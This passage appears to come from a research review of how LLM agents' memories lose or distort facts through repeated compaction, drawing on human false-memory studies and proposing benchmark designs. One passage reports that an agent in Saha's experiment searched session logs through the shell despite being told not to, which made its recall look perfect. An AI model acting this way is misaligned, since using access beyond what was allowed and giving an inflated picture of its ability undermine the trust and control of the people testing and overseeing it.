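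Other chains lose some claims early on, and after that the model reproduces the text with little change. The loss rate can also rise, for instance if each rewrite makes the text vaguer and easier to misread. The table shows the survival of claims in three made-up chains.

| Round | Constant loss | Settling | Rising loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 85% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 94% | 78% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 74% | 70% | 76% |
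| 50 | 22% | 70% | under 1% |

The three are hard to tell apart after 10 rounds but very different by round 50. The share of remaining claims that survive the next round distinguishes them much earlier. It stays at 97% under constant loss, climbs towards 100% in a chain that settles, and falls when loss is rising. If the number of claims remaining is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the first case gives a straight line, the second a curve that flattens, and the third a curve that bends downwards.

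A curve can also flatten while the text is still losing claims. Suppose half the claims are prominent and have a 99% chance of surviving each round, while the other half are minor and have an 80% chance. Overall survival is 51% after 10 rounds and 30% after 50. The curve flattens because most of the minor claims disappear early, and the prominent ones then disappear slowly. Plotting each type of claim separately or checking whether the text has stopped changing reveals this.

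A text that has stopped changing may still be wrong. The summary of Dana's payroll request could repeat "the 15th" in every later round. The tester therefore needs to compare each version with the previous one to see whether the text has stopped changing, and with the history to see whether it is accurate.

### A chain of human summaries

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, ran a human experiment that is close to this test. They had online workers shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, to 1,000 characters, then 500, 250, 125 and 64. Each worker started from the previous summary, and there were eight such chains per abstract. In the one-pass arm, workers shortened the original abstract directly to each length. All workers could see the text while writing, as a model does.

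At the same length, the chains preserved fewer facts than the one-pass summaries. The difference was greatest for the study's conclusion, which the chains represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often. In the 64-character summaries, 4% of the facts fully preserved by the chains were conclusions and 29% were details about the participants, compared with 13% and 14% for the one-pass summaries. The final summary in one chain contradicted the abstract's conclusion that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death overall, but a lower one after adjustment for smoking and other factors.

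Whether the rate of loss fell or rose along the chain depended on what the researchers counted. The more rewrites a key phrase had survived, the more likely it was to survive the next one, but whole facts became less likely to survive with each step. A tester who only searches a memory for the right words could therefore miss growing damage to its meaning. However, the length limit halved at every step, so the loss of facts may be due more to the tighter limit than to repeated rewriting.

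A good summary could also help the next worker. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that summaries written from the best version at the previous step preserved most kinds of fact, though not the conclusion, about as well as summaries of the original abstract did. In the later steps, summaries that kept the original key phrases lost less than paraphrases of similar quality. This suggests telling an agent to copy names, dates and numbers exactly, even when it rewords everything else.

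### Chains of language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied the serial design to six language models, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, with five chains per text. Depending on the task, the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step, so their results concern style, not factual accuracy.

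They were looking for attractors, which are states that chains approach from many different starting points. To find one, they fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of each chain:

final value = a + b × initial value

If *b* is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it began. The strength of the attractor is 1 − *b*, and its position is *a* ÷ (1 − *b*), the value that the line leaves unchanged. For example, if *a* is 300 characters and *b* is 0.4, the attractor is at 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700 after one chain of 50 steps and to 580 after a second.

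The pull was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and it was stronger for toxicity than for the other properties. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor, but the definition is lenient, since any slope between −1 and 1 counts as one.

The results of the first step did not always predict those of later ones. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but much more toxic after nine. Someone choosing a model to rewrite an agent's memory could likewise pick the wrong one after testing only a single round.

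Researchers can adapt the method to claims by running the chain on two histories that are identical except for a retry limit, which is 7 in one and 4 in the other. If both memories end up with a limit of 3, the model has replaced the recorded limits with a more typical value. If the number disappears from both, the problem is omission.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured factual accuracy. They had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, using 150 texts from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news). Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the facts in each English version against the original. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds through Thai, it described a small car receiving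 $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

Texts lost facts faster when translated through Thai than through French. With Llama 3.1 8B on news, the score for factual accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.018 per round through Thai and 0.004 through French. These averages don't show how the rate of loss changes along a chain. In a chain that used two models and four intermediate languages, the score was 0.054 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100, so it levelled off only after nearly all the facts were gone. Reaching 0.054 in 10 rounds takes a loss of about a quarter of the remaining score per round, and if that rate had continued, the score would have been too small to measure by round 100.

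Rephrasing is closer to what an agent does with its notes. Mohamed and colleagues asked models to rephrase 30 news texts 100 times while preserving the full meaning. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the end.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, strongly affected how much accuracy the texts lost. At a temperature near zero, texts translated through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, they kept getting worse. A likely reason is that near zero the same input almost always gives the same output, so once a model reproduces a text unchanged, it will keep doing so. This stability isn't guaranteed for an agent that receives new messages between rounds, because its input keeps changing.

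Models also preserved more when instructed not to add, omit or modify any detail than when simply asked for a translation. The effects of temperature and prompting are more likely to carry over to current agents than the exact rates of loss, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters and agents rarely translate their notes back and forth.

### Repeated compaction in 2026

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested the kind of information that working agents need. They placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, each mentioned once. Every constraint, such as a retry limit of 7 or a client's veto of the popular database Redis, differed from the usual default. A model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model then summarised the summary, for three rounds in total.

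| | Constraints kept | Share surviving this round | Total compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 91% | 91% | 9× |
| Round 2 | 62% | 68% | 17× |
| Round 3 | 46% | 74% | 31× |

The loss varied from round to round, although three rounds are too few to establish a curve. The model kept every constraint when it had the full conversation in context, so reading errors do not explain the result. But the experiment did not include a one-pass summary at 17× or 31× compression, so some of the loss in the later rounds may come from fitting the conversation into less space rather than from repeated rewriting.

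Shortening alone can destroy much of the information in a text. Zahn and Chana also had four models compress a set of pharmacological facts once, at various ratios, and then tested the models' recall of those facts.

| Compression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5× | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10× | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
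| 20× | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

These facts were dense with numbers, which makes them harder to summarise than ordinary conversation. Even so, GPT-5.4 did better at 5× compression than at 2×, and in a separate test a Claude model answered 8 of 20 questions correctly after compression of nearly 37×. The results evidently depended on what the model wrote down as well as how much room it had. Without a comparison arm that summarises only once, a tester could easily attribute losses from the first summary to repetition.

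A test for lost claims should include tasks that depend on the claims as well as direct questions about them. When asked directly in the separate test, the model admitted that it didn't have the other 12 facts and never gave a wrong value. But after losing project constraints, it kept working with the usual defaults and gave no sign that anything was missing.

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, ran much longer chains. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 audited 64 source files, with a context limit low enough to force 108 compactions in one run and 138 in another. At the start, the agent read ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, from a file that the test then deleted.

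In the first run, the facts existed only in the conversation. The first summary contained none of them, and neither did 105 of the next 107. The two exceptions came just after one of the agent's searches accidentally brought the facts back into its context, and the next summary dropped them again.

In the second run, a program put all ten facts back into the context after every compaction, so the agent always had them. The summaries alone would not have kept them available, since the facts appeared in none of the first three summaries, 53 of the next 63 and none of the last 72.

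Every summary in both runs contained either all ten facts or none of them, so the facts provide far less evidence than ten independent claims would. They also had little to do with the audit, which gave the model a reason to leave them out. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes "summarization drift" as a gradual slide towards a generic version of the past, but here the loss was abrupt. If many chains each lost all their facts at once, but at different points, their average would still decline smoothly. Testers should therefore look at individual chains before concluding that memories fade gradually.

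In its final answers in the first run, the agent listed all ten facts correctly, but it had found them by searching session logs on the disk, despite being instructed not to use the shell. A tester who checked only those answers would have wrongly recorded perfect memory. It is safer to block access to the history during the test and to score the stored text as well as the answers.

Saha had only one run per condition, and all of these experiments used planted facts. Liu and Zhao followed memories that models had written naturally and found that errors about timing and about whether events had happened increased over successive rounds. But the memories and the settings also changed between rounds, so the increase can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

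### How much a short memory can hold

Colaco and Lahjouji approach the problem through rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that relates the size of a compressed record to the errors it causes. Suppose an agent has a memory of B bits and must answer a question. If H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the question but has no memory to consult, and N is the number of possible answers, then:

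chance of error ≥ (H − B − 1) ÷ log₂ N

For example, twelve unrelated facts that each have 1,024 equally likely values require 10 bits each, so a question that asks for all twelve has H = 120 and log₂ N = 120. With a memory of 60 bits, the chance of at least one mistake is no less than 59 ÷ 120, or 49%, for any model and prompt.

Most summaries are far from this limit. The 120 bits in this example are only 15 bytes, and a 200-word summary can hold far more. The bound explains why extreme compression must fail, but ordinary omissions usually come from a poor choice of what to keep.

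A model that must write its memory before it knows the question has to store more information than one that already knows it. Colaco and Lahjouji measure this extra information as the uncertainty about which question will come, which is about 3.6 bits for twelve equally likely questions, each about one fact. The actual difference in this example is 110 bits, since a memory that can answer any of the questions needs 120 bits, while one written for a known question needs 10. The case for keeping the original until the question arrives is therefore stronger than their formula suggests.

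The bound does not depend on the number of rounds. A related result, the data-processing inequality, implies that rewriting a memory without access to the history cannot add information about that history, so a lost detail can come back only through a guess. But the model could copy the text and lose nothing, so the theory sets no rate at which repeated rewriting must destroy information.

A constant loss rate would not produce the faster-than-linear growth in error that Colaco and Lahjouji predict. If each round keeps 97% of the remaining claims, the error is 3% after one round and 26% after ten, whereas linear growth would make it 30%. Error can grow faster than linearly only if the loss rate rises, for example because earlier mistakes cause new ones. Even then, it can do so only for a while, since error cannot exceed 100%.

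### The COMPACT-Bench experiment

To test the prediction, Colaco and Lahjouji ran a small version of COMPACT-Bench, their proposed benchmark for memory compression. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The model read a long document containing twelve facts, one chunk at a time, and compacted its memory at intervals. In one condition, each new summary replaced the old memory. In the other, an archive kept every chunk, and the model retrieved the relevant ones at the end. In both conditions, they finished by asking the model for all twelve facts.

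Recall stayed near 0.95 with the archive, no matter how often the model compacted. With repeated summaries, recall ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 and was lowest when compaction was most frequent. This is good evidence that the archive worked better in this setting.

It is much weaker evidence for faster-than-linear growth. With summaries, the share of facts lost ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, so the worst result was only about 1.5 times the best. If the most frequent condition had at least twice as many compactions as the least frequent, error grew more slowly than the number of compactions. Much of the loss was already present at the lowest frequency. Error could still start high and later accelerate, but showing this would require results from many more rounds, starting with the first.

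Colaco and Lahjouji say that the archive and summary conditions have the same average budget, but the archive keeps the whole document while the summary replaces it. The budgets could be equal only in how much text the model reads at one time. The archive is far larger on the scale they propose for the benchmark, which divides all retained memory by the length of the history.

This comparison can still be fair for a developer deciding whether to store transcripts, because disk space is cheap and room in the context window is scarce. It is less fair as a test of whether repetition causes the damage, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model may summarise badly even in one pass, and the experiment didn't include a one-pass summary of the same length for comparison.

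The task also favours the archive, because facts stored as keys and values are easy to find when the question contains the key. Colaco and Lahjouji note that tests overstate how well retrieval works when the questions share words with the stored text, and they plan to avoid such matches in the full benchmark. An archive also becomes harder to search as it grows, as Mem0's results at 10 million tokens showed.

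A fairer experiment would let the model read the same number of tokens in every arm, report storage separately and include questions whose wording differs from the record. It could also add an arm with both a summary and a searchable archive, the combination that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* recommends for any agent that runs for more than a few sessions.

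## Details that never occurred

Planting facts in an agent's history and asking about them later can show which details are missing from its memory. This method is less useful for finding confabulated (invented) details, because an agent that is asked only about real events has few chances to report one that never happened. For example, a question about Dana's deadline or file format would not have turned up the invented phrase "by email". To find such details, a tester also has to ask about lures, which are plausible items that never occurred.

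Psychologists have two reliable ways to make people accept lures. They can present many related items but leave out an obvious one, or they can supply a wrong detail after the event.

### The missing word

*Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) used the first method, which James Deese had tried in 1959. People studied lists of 12 words that all related to one absent word. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". When people recalled a list immediately afterwards, they included the absent word 40% of the time. In recognition tests, where they judged single words as studied or new, they accepted the absent words about as often as the studied ones (0.98 to 1.11 times as often, depending on the condition). Psychologists now call this the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, or DRM.

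The effect doesn't depend on having recalled the list first. Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025), in *How gist and association affect false memory*, played 15-word lists to 530 students at one word every two seconds. After two minutes of arithmetic, the students accepted 66% of the listed words and 60% of the absent ones. But the effect varies greatly between lists. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists built to produce false memories. Some fooled 60% or more of the people tested, and others fooled far fewer.

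### Gist and verbatim memory

Fuzzy-trace theory explains the effect by proposing that people store two kinds of memory trace. A verbatim trace records the surface details of an item, such as the sound of the speaker saying "bed". A gist trace records meaning, such as the list's theme of sleep. Retrieving a verbatim trace supports true memories and helps a person reject false ones, but a gist trace supports both true and false memories, because "sleep" fits the meaning of the list as well as "bed" does. Gist also fades more slowly, so people depend on it more as time passes. This fits the growing share of distortions that Bergman and Roediger found when people retold Bartlett's story after long delays.

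A competing account is that each listed word activates its associates in memory, so the absent word receives activation from many words at once. Chang and colleagues compared the two accounts by having people rate, on a seven-point scale, how closely the words on each list were related in meaning. These ratings best predicted false recognition, while the strength of the associations leading to the absent word best predicted false recall. Someone designing new materials for a recognition test should therefore check that each set has a clear overall theme as well as members linked to the absent word.

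People can also build a false memory out of true parts, which psychologists call a conjunction error. *Merging of long-term memories in an insect* (Martin-Ordas and Smulders, 2015) gives the example of someone who studies "inside" and "consult" and later wrongly recognises "insult". Tim's four months of violin practice, from Liu and Zhao's audit, similarly combined two details from the record, the violin and the four months.

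### A wrong detail supplied afterwards

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) introduced the wrong detail through a single verb. Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. In other versions of the question, the verb was "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimate ranged from 31.8 mph for "contacted" to 40.8 mph for "smashed". The real speed had little influence on the estimates, which averaged 37.7 mph for a 20 mph crash and 36.1 mph for one of the 40 mph crashes.

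The verb could simply have biased the answers by tipping unsure students towards a higher number. A second experiment therefore tested whether it also changed their memory of other details. After watching a new film, 50 students answered the speed question with "smashed", 50 answered it with "hit" and 50 were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen broken glass. The film had none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group with no speed question. The difference remained among students who had given similar speeds. Of those who estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% reported glass after "smashed" and 9% after "hit". Loftus and Palmer suggested that people merge what they see and what they learn later into one memory, and can no longer tell which details came from which source.

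The standard design came four years later and has three stages: an event, later information about it, and a test. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stopped at a stop sign or a yield sign and then knocked down a pedestrian. The seventeenth of 20 questions mentioned a sign in passing, and for about half the students it was the wrong sign. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students chose between two slides that differed only in the sign. They chose correctly 75% of the time if the question had mentioned the right sign and 41% of the time if it had mentioned the wrong one, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

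Loftus and colleagues tested whether the misled students had remembered the right sign but chosen the other to please the experimenters. They ran the experiment on 90 more people, explained its purpose afterwards and asked which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen wrongly, only 12% now got both answers right. In a further experiment with 648 students, the wrong detail did more harm when students read it just before the test, after their memory of the sign had faded, than when they read it immediately after the slides. Students who read nothing about a sign were up to 87% correct at first but were guessing after two days.

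The effect has held up well. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combined 480 studies with 59,079 participants and found that misinformation lowered accuracy by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on average, though results varied widely. Warning people after they had encountered the misinformation reduced the effect. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the timing experiment online with a video made in the game Grand Theft Auto. The effect was smaller but still present when people chose from four answers and bet points on their confidence, so a wish to give the expected answer seems to explain part of it.

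Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, argues that fuzzy-trace theory explains the acceptance of related words well but misinformation less well. A yield sign is not the gist of a stop sign, and the misled students had read the words "yield sign". Whether a person notices the conflict matters more. According to the discrepancy detection principle, people are more likely to change their recollection if they do not immediately notice that a new detail disagrees with what they remember. An agent whose memory has faded from "14 April" to "mid-April" is in a similar position, because a later mention of the 15th no longer conflicts with anything it has stored.

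### Giving the word lists to language models

Two studies gave DRM lists to language models. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) had GPT-4.1 study 120 words from eight lists and then judge 48 words as old or new. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 lists to six open models and asked about 168 words one at a time, with 30 variations of the prompt. The difference in the table's last column suggests a DRM effect, because it subtracts a model's general tendency to say it has seen a word.

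| Model | Absent theme words accepted | Other unstudied words accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | −1.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

People who studied the lists that de Langis and colleagues used had accepted 70% of the absent words. Among the models, only Gemma 2 9B shows a sizeable effect. Qwen2 7B accepted the most absent words, but it accepted unrelated words just as readily. GPT-4.1 accepted about one absent word per test. Cao and colleagues also tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which rejected every absent word.

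These results reveal little about an agent's memory because the lists were still in the context window during the test. The models could look back at them, like a person taking a memory test with the list on the table.

Both studies also used published lists, which appear in many papers and web pages. A model that recognises a list may know which word is missing and that the word is a trap, so it could reject the word without consulting the list. A model might also have seen "sleep" discussed alongside the lists so often that it mistakes the word for a member. In either case, the score no longer measures memory alone. During pilot runs for an agent experiment described below, Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing words of the classic lists, and the experimenter had to build new lists from records of which words people associate with each other.

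New lists prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but they don't hide the purpose of the test. Fifteen words that all relate to a missing sixteenth, as "bed", "rest" and "awake" relate to "sleep", still look like a DRM experiment. Related events scattered through ordinary conversations would be harder to recognise as a test.

Models are more vulnerable to false combinations. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 study 980 pairs of invented objects and locations and then judge those pairs along with 980 false ones made by recombining them. When each object and location had appeared in only one pair, the model accepted 16.9% of the false pairs. When each had appeared in 20 pairs, it accepted 52.5%. It accepted 97.0% and 98.8% of the true pairs, so a test without recombined pairs would have shown near-perfect memory in both cases.

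The names were invented, so the model could not have known the pairs from training. An agent that tracks 20 clients and 20 deadlines could have a similar problem, and it would be worse if a consolidated entry listed the clients in one sentence and the deadlines in another.

False acceptances also rose during the test, from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280. All the questions shared one growing context, so the rise could come from the context's length or from the earlier questions, half of which falsely paired familiar names. A tester can avoid this by asking each question in a fresh session.

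### Ten nights of rewriting

Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, followed an agent as it repeatedly rewrote its memory, with no list involved. The November 2026 experiment tested neuroscientist Erik Hoel's hypothesis that dreams replay the day in a distorted form so that the brain does not fit itself too closely to recent events. Zou therefore corrupted the transcripts that the agent read before each nightly rewrite, to see whether this would make its memory more general. The experiment also shows what happens to wrong details that reach a memory store.

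The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, processed ten simulated days of about 130,000 tokens each, mostly text from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Each night, it read the day's transcript and its current memory, then returned a list of entries to add, update or merge. The memory limit was 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth, when it equaled about 9% of everything the agent had read. If the memory exceeded the limit, a program removed details from the least important entries first but kept each entry's one-line summary.

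Zou tested two kinds of corruption. In the first, a separate prompt was used to make the model change one or two details in a turn to plausible wrong ones. For example, a question about which US state produces the most peaches became a question about cherries. Alternatively, the program replaced the whole turn with one by the same speaker from an earlier day. In the second kind, random text from *Moby-Dick* replaced or interrupted a turn. Each kind affected 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of turns. Zou also included an uncorrupted condition and one without rewriting, and ran each of the ten conditions on three different histories, for 30 runs.

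After the tenth night, the agent answered 84 questions from memory for each history. The table also shows its overnight loss, the drop in accuracy from the evening, when it could still read that day's transcript, to the next morning.

| Condition | Final recall | Recall when the answer needed several conversations | Overnight loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rewriting | 76% | 71% | 8 |
| Details altered, 5% of turns | 76% | 67% | 8 |
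| Details altered, 10% | 71% | 61% | 13 |
| Details altered, 20% | 69% | 59% | 16 |
| Details altered, 40% | 60% | 45% | 21 |
| Random text, 5% of turns | 78% | 76% | 10 |
| Random text, 10% | 77% | 74% | 10 |
| Random text, 20% | 70% | 61% | 14 |
| Random text, 40% | 76% | 73% | 14 |
| No rewriting | 14% | 0% | 26 |

The last row shows that rewriting was far better than keeping only the most recent turns. Without rewriting, the agent ended with the latest 117,000 tokens of conversation, less than one full day, and could not search the other nine days. The experiment therefore does not show whether rewriting would beat a searchable archive of the raw record.

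Altered details caused clear damage at the highest rate, but at 20% the loss was within the variation between histories. Random text made no consistent difference, even though at the highest rate it changed 40% of the turns that contained an answer, compared with 37% for altered details.

The model seems to have detected the random text and kept it out of its memory. After nine nights of one run at the highest rate, the memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*, although the rewriting prompt had not mentioned corruption. The corresponding run with altered details had one such note. These counts come from a single run of each kind, but they fit the discrepancy detection principle, since a whaling passage in the middle of a chat is easier to notice than a wrong fruit.

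Many answers appeared in more than one turn, and Zou tested questions where the corruption reached some of these turns but left at least one intact. The agent answered 79% of these questions correctly when the corruption was random text. With altered details it answered 40% correctly, compared with 75% under clean rewriting, so a plausible wrong detail often overrode a correct statement that the model had also read.

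Not all of this can fairly be attributed to the model. When one turn has peaches and another has cherries, the transcript doesn't show which is true, so a memory can at best record the conflict. The single corruption note suggests that the model seldom did this. Replacing a turn with an older one also removes the answer from that turn without necessarily supplying a false one, so some of the wrong answers may have come from omission. Distinguishing these from wrong answers caused by false details would require scoring the memory text itself.

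The resemblance to the misinformation effect is also incomplete. The wrong detail always came after the event in the human experiments, whereas the altered turn in this experiment could come before or after the intact one, and the model often read both in the same night.

The corruption did not bring the benefit that Hoel's hypothesis predicts. Each history contained 12 facts about the user that should have changed how the agent helped with new tasks, such as that the user never had more than about 15 minutes at a time. With clean rewriting, the agent acted on 64% of these facts in tasks like those in the original conversations and 53% in tasks of a different kind. No corrupted condition did better, though with only 12 facts per history the test could have missed a modest benefit.

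### Why older memories did not get worse

Under clean rewriting, the agent's recall of facts between one and ten nights old ranged from 59% to 89% and did not decline as the facts got older. This seems to conflict with the chains in the previous section, such as Zahn and Chana's, which lost more than half the planted constraints within three summaries.

The likely explanation is that most facts did not go through ten rewrites. The model returned only changes, and entries it did not mention stayed as they were, so a fact from the second night could reach the tenth without the model ever rewording it. The memory also grew every night, and the limit removed only about 52 details over the whole period and never deleted an entry. A memory's age in days is therefore a poor measure of how many times a model has rewritten it, and a tester should log each entry's rewrites separately.

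Several other limits affect what the results show about false details. Zou tested only one model, and another model might fail to recognise random text and store it. The experiment left out LongMemEval's temporal questions because the simulated days mixed several users' histories and broke their timelines, so it largely could not detect mistakes like Dana's wrong date. Each history also had 16 questions about things the user never said. These were the experiment's closest test for confabulation in everyday content, but the recall score leaves them out.

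### Where a lure could get in

On the eleventh day, the agent encountered the newly built DRM lists in ordinary conversation. It answered questions about them that evening and again after one more rewrite. It did not accept a word absent from the lists in any of the 30 runs.

Zou's explanation is that the agent cannot read back a word that nobody wrote into its memory. A person who hears "bed", "rest" and "awake" also forms an impression of sleep, and during the test that impression feels like a memory. The agent keeps only text from a conversation, and if that text lists the words, the agent can check whether "sleep" is among them.

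This works only if the text lists the words. In this experiment it probably did, since the agent could also recall 93% to 100% of an ordered list in every run that Zou could score. In two runs where the corruption had affected the turn containing that list, the agent said it had no record of the list and did not invent one. But the word lists went through only one rewrite, in a memory with plenty of room, so the experiment shows that Claude Opus 5.5 resisted lures while it still had a nearly verbatim record.

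Gist errors become possible when a model merges many items under one heading. Suppose that a user mentions, over several weeks, that the removal van came late, the sofa did not fit through the door, the boiler engineer never turned up and the previous tenant's post kept arriving. A later consolidation might produce this entry:

*User had a chaotic move: late van, furniture too big, no hot water, missing keys.*

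"No hot water" is a guess based on the engineer's absence. "Missing keys" has no basis except that keys often go missing in chaotic moves.

An agent can also accept a lure that was never written into its memory. If another round shortens the entry to "User had a chaotic move", an agent that has to say whether the keys went missing has only the gist to rely on, as in the human experiments. A cautious model would answer that it has no record of this, but a less cautious one might say yes. Zou's memory format would allow this, because each entry has a one-line gist and a set of details, and the details are dropped first. However, the size limit was never tight enough to reduce many entries to their gist.

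The rewriting prompt encouraged some merging, with instructions to connect each day's events to existing memories and to "Keep the gist. Exact wording can go." In one clean run, an entry about the user's promise to make a slideshow for a sister's wedding ends with the remark that the wedding "may be what Noah missed school for". The "may" marks the link as a guess. If a later rewrite dropped it, the entry would state as fact a connection that nobody had established and that could be false.

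### A test for gist errors after merging

A suitable test would replace word lists with sets of everyday events. A tester could write 24 sets of 14 events, each set built around a theme such as moving house, planning a conference or looking after a sick dog. People would then rate how coherent each set is, and the tester would replace the weak ones. The ratings matter because the published word lists varied so much even though experts had built them.

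For each history, the tester holds out two events from every set and scatters the other 12 through unrelated conversations over several sessions. The held-out pair changes with each history, so after seven histories every event has been a lure once and a real event six times. If a model accepts an event more often because it is common in life, this affects lures and real events equally.

The comparison needs four arms:

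- **Separate entries:** the agent stores each event in its own entry and never merges them.
- **Forced merging:** the agent has to reduce each theme to one entry of about 40 words, then combine the 24 entries into 12 and the 12 into 6.
- **Shortening without merging:** the agent shortens each event's entry by itself until the memory is as small as the merged one.
- **Raw-record control:** the agent searches the original conversations.

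The third arm is easy to leave out, but without it a tester could not tell whether false details came from combining events or from having fewer words to describe each one.

In the test, the agent reads a statement about an event in a fresh session and answers that the event happened, that it did not happen, or that the memory doesn't contain the answer. The test uses four kinds of statement to distinguish the possible errors.

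| Statement | Example | What accepting it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | The sofa did not fit through the door | Correct memory |
| Held-out event | The keys went missing | Gist error |
| Recombined event | The boiler engineer came late | Conjunction error |
| Event from a theme absent from this history | The dog swallowed a sock | General readiness to agree |

If A is the share of statements of one kind that the agent accepts, the score for gist errors is:

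G = A(held-out events) − A(events from absent themes)

Suppose an agent with merged entries accepts 18% of held-out events and 3% of events from absent themes, so G is 15 points. If the same agent accepts 5% of held-out events and 3% of events from absent themes after shortening without merging, G is 2 points, and merging accounts for the other 13. The same subtraction with recombined events gives a score for conjunction errors. The tester should report both scores alongside the share of real events that the agent still accepts, since an agent that answers "the memory doesn't say" to everything would otherwise appear to perform perfectly.

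The tester should also search the stored text for each lure the agent accepted. If the lure is there, a rewrite added it, and saving every version shows in which round. If it isn't, the agent inferred it while answering. A check at the time of writing could catch the first kind of error, while the second calls for an agent more willing to admit gaps in its memory.

One history supplies 48 held-out events. If the agent accepts none of them, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 6%, or higher because merged events are not independent. A dozen histories would be a sensible minimum for claiming that a system does not make gist errors.

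### A test for wrong details that arrive later

The other test adapts the three-stage design. *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* describes a version that tests each person on many details, which suits agents better than testing a single road sign. Participants saw 100 photographs of two crimes, then 100 sentences about them, 24 of which contradicted the photographs. Each test question had three possible answers.

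For an agent, the original detail should come from a document that settles the matter, such as a signed quote from a supplier for £4,180. Some sessions later, a colleague mentions "the £4,610 quote" while asking about something else. The test question is what price the signed quote gave, and the options are £4,180, £4,610, a third price that nobody mentioned and "the memory doesn't say". The three prices swap roles between histories.

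The colleague's message must not read like a real update, such as news that the supplier had raised the price. The rewriting instructions also matter. Zou prompted the model to keep the newer version when something had changed, which is sensible for real updates but also favors a later mistake. A memory that keeps both prices and records where each came from should count as correct.

The design then varies both the later message and the number of rewrites before and after it. For each detail, the later message gives the right value, gives a wrong value or doesn't mention the matter. It arrives after the original has been through 1, 5 or 10 rewrites, and the test follows after another 1, 5 or 10. The original details enter the history at different points, so that all the questions fall after round 20. Loftus and her coauthors wanted to vary both intervals this way but would have needed nearly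 three times as many students, and their colleagues were already complaining that the experiments were using up the department's volunteers too fast. With agents, a history with 54 details covers each of the 27 combinations twice, so 20 histories give 40 observations of each.

The counts measure distortion from rewriting only if these rewrites reword the relevant entries. An agent that edits only selected entries, as Zou's did, could leave the original price untouched for ten rounds. The tester can either make the agent rewrite its whole memory each round or count the changes to each entry.

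The effect of the wrong detail is:

M = P(wrong value | the later message gave it) − P(same value | no later mention)

The subtraction removes cases in which the agent would have picked that value anyway. If vagueness makes a memory easier to mislead, M should grow with the number of rewrites before the wrong detail is introduced. If M rises from 8 points after one earlier rewrite to 30 after ten, for example, the tester can check whether the agent picked the wrong value more often when the stored price had already become "about £4,000" or disappeared. If M grows only with the number of rewrites after the wrong detail, the agent more likely kept both values in memory for a while and later dropped the right one.

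The effects of misinformation are much easier to trace in agents than in people. Loftus and Schooler (1985) list three reasons why a misled person might give the wrong answer. The person may be going along with what the experiment seems to call for, may never have stored the original detail, or may have a memory that the misinformation altered. Psychologists have spent decades trying to tell these apart without being able to inspect the memory itself. With an agent, a tester can read the memory store before the agent receives the wrong detail and again at the test.

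| Stored before the wrong detail arrived | Stored at the test | Why the agent gave the wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Right value | Both values | It chose wrongly while answering |
| Neither value | Wrong value | The wrong detail filled a gap |
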